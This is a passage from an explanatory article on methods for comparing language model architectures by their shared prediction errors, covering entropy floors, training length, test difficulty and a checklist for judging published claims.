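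Residuals already account for unequal entropy floors, but perplexities do not. Jumelet and Zuidema's masked model, DeBERTa, had a much lower perplexity than GPT-2 (71.1 against 192.8) because filling in a hidden word is easier than predicting the next one. The lowest achievable perplexity for DeBERTa was 63.9, so it was 11% above its floor, while GPT-2 was only 5% above its own.

The length of training can also change the results. Jumelet and Zuidema's next-word models approached their final performance more slowly than the masked models but ended closer to the floor, so comparing them early in training would have favoured the masked models. Stopping early could also exaggerate agreement, since Michaelov and colleagues found that models of different designs all start by matching overall word frequencies. Two half-trained networks would both assign too much probability to common words, which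 would make their residuals correlated.

The experimenter can detect this by calculating the correlations at several points during training. If the correlation between a transformer and an LSTM falls steadily as they learn, much of their early agreement came from incomplete training. It also helps to compare networks both at the same distance from the truth and after the same number of steps.

### Tests that are too easy

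If every network predicts the test sentences almost perfectly, the residuals are tiny and consist mostly of random variation between seeds. All the correlations will be close to zero, including those between networks with the same architecture and sample. An experimenter who looked only at pairs with different architectures might conclude that architecture matters a great deal, when the test could not detect any shared error.

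*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) shows that differences between networks can be concentrated in a few hard cases. It compared three seeds in 3,264 test conditions, using a score based on accuracy. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.020, but in a tenth of the conditions it was at least about 0.160. The grammatical phenomena with larger gaps also tended to have lower accuracy. If the test had left out these phenomena, the three networks would have seemed almost interchangeable.

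A test can also be so hard that the networks learn almost nothing. They may then share errors only because they all fall back on word frequencies. The most useful sentences are those on which networks do clearly better than word frequencies alone would allow, but still make errors that recur across seeds.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions help in judging a claim that architecture makes models agree, or that it doesn't:

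1. Do the models differ only in architecture, or also in training text, tokenizer, size or starting weights?
2. Did the researchers tune each architecture with the same effort, and does the result hold under other reasonable settings?
3. How many seeds and separate training samples did they use for each architecture?
4. Did they compare the models' answers to the same questions, or only their average scores?
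5. How did they separate shared errors from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce?
6. Did they train the models for long enough, and correct for differences in entropy floor if they compared perplexities?
7. Do two models that differ only in their seeds make similar errors on the test? If not, the test can't show that a change of architecture makes errors less similar.
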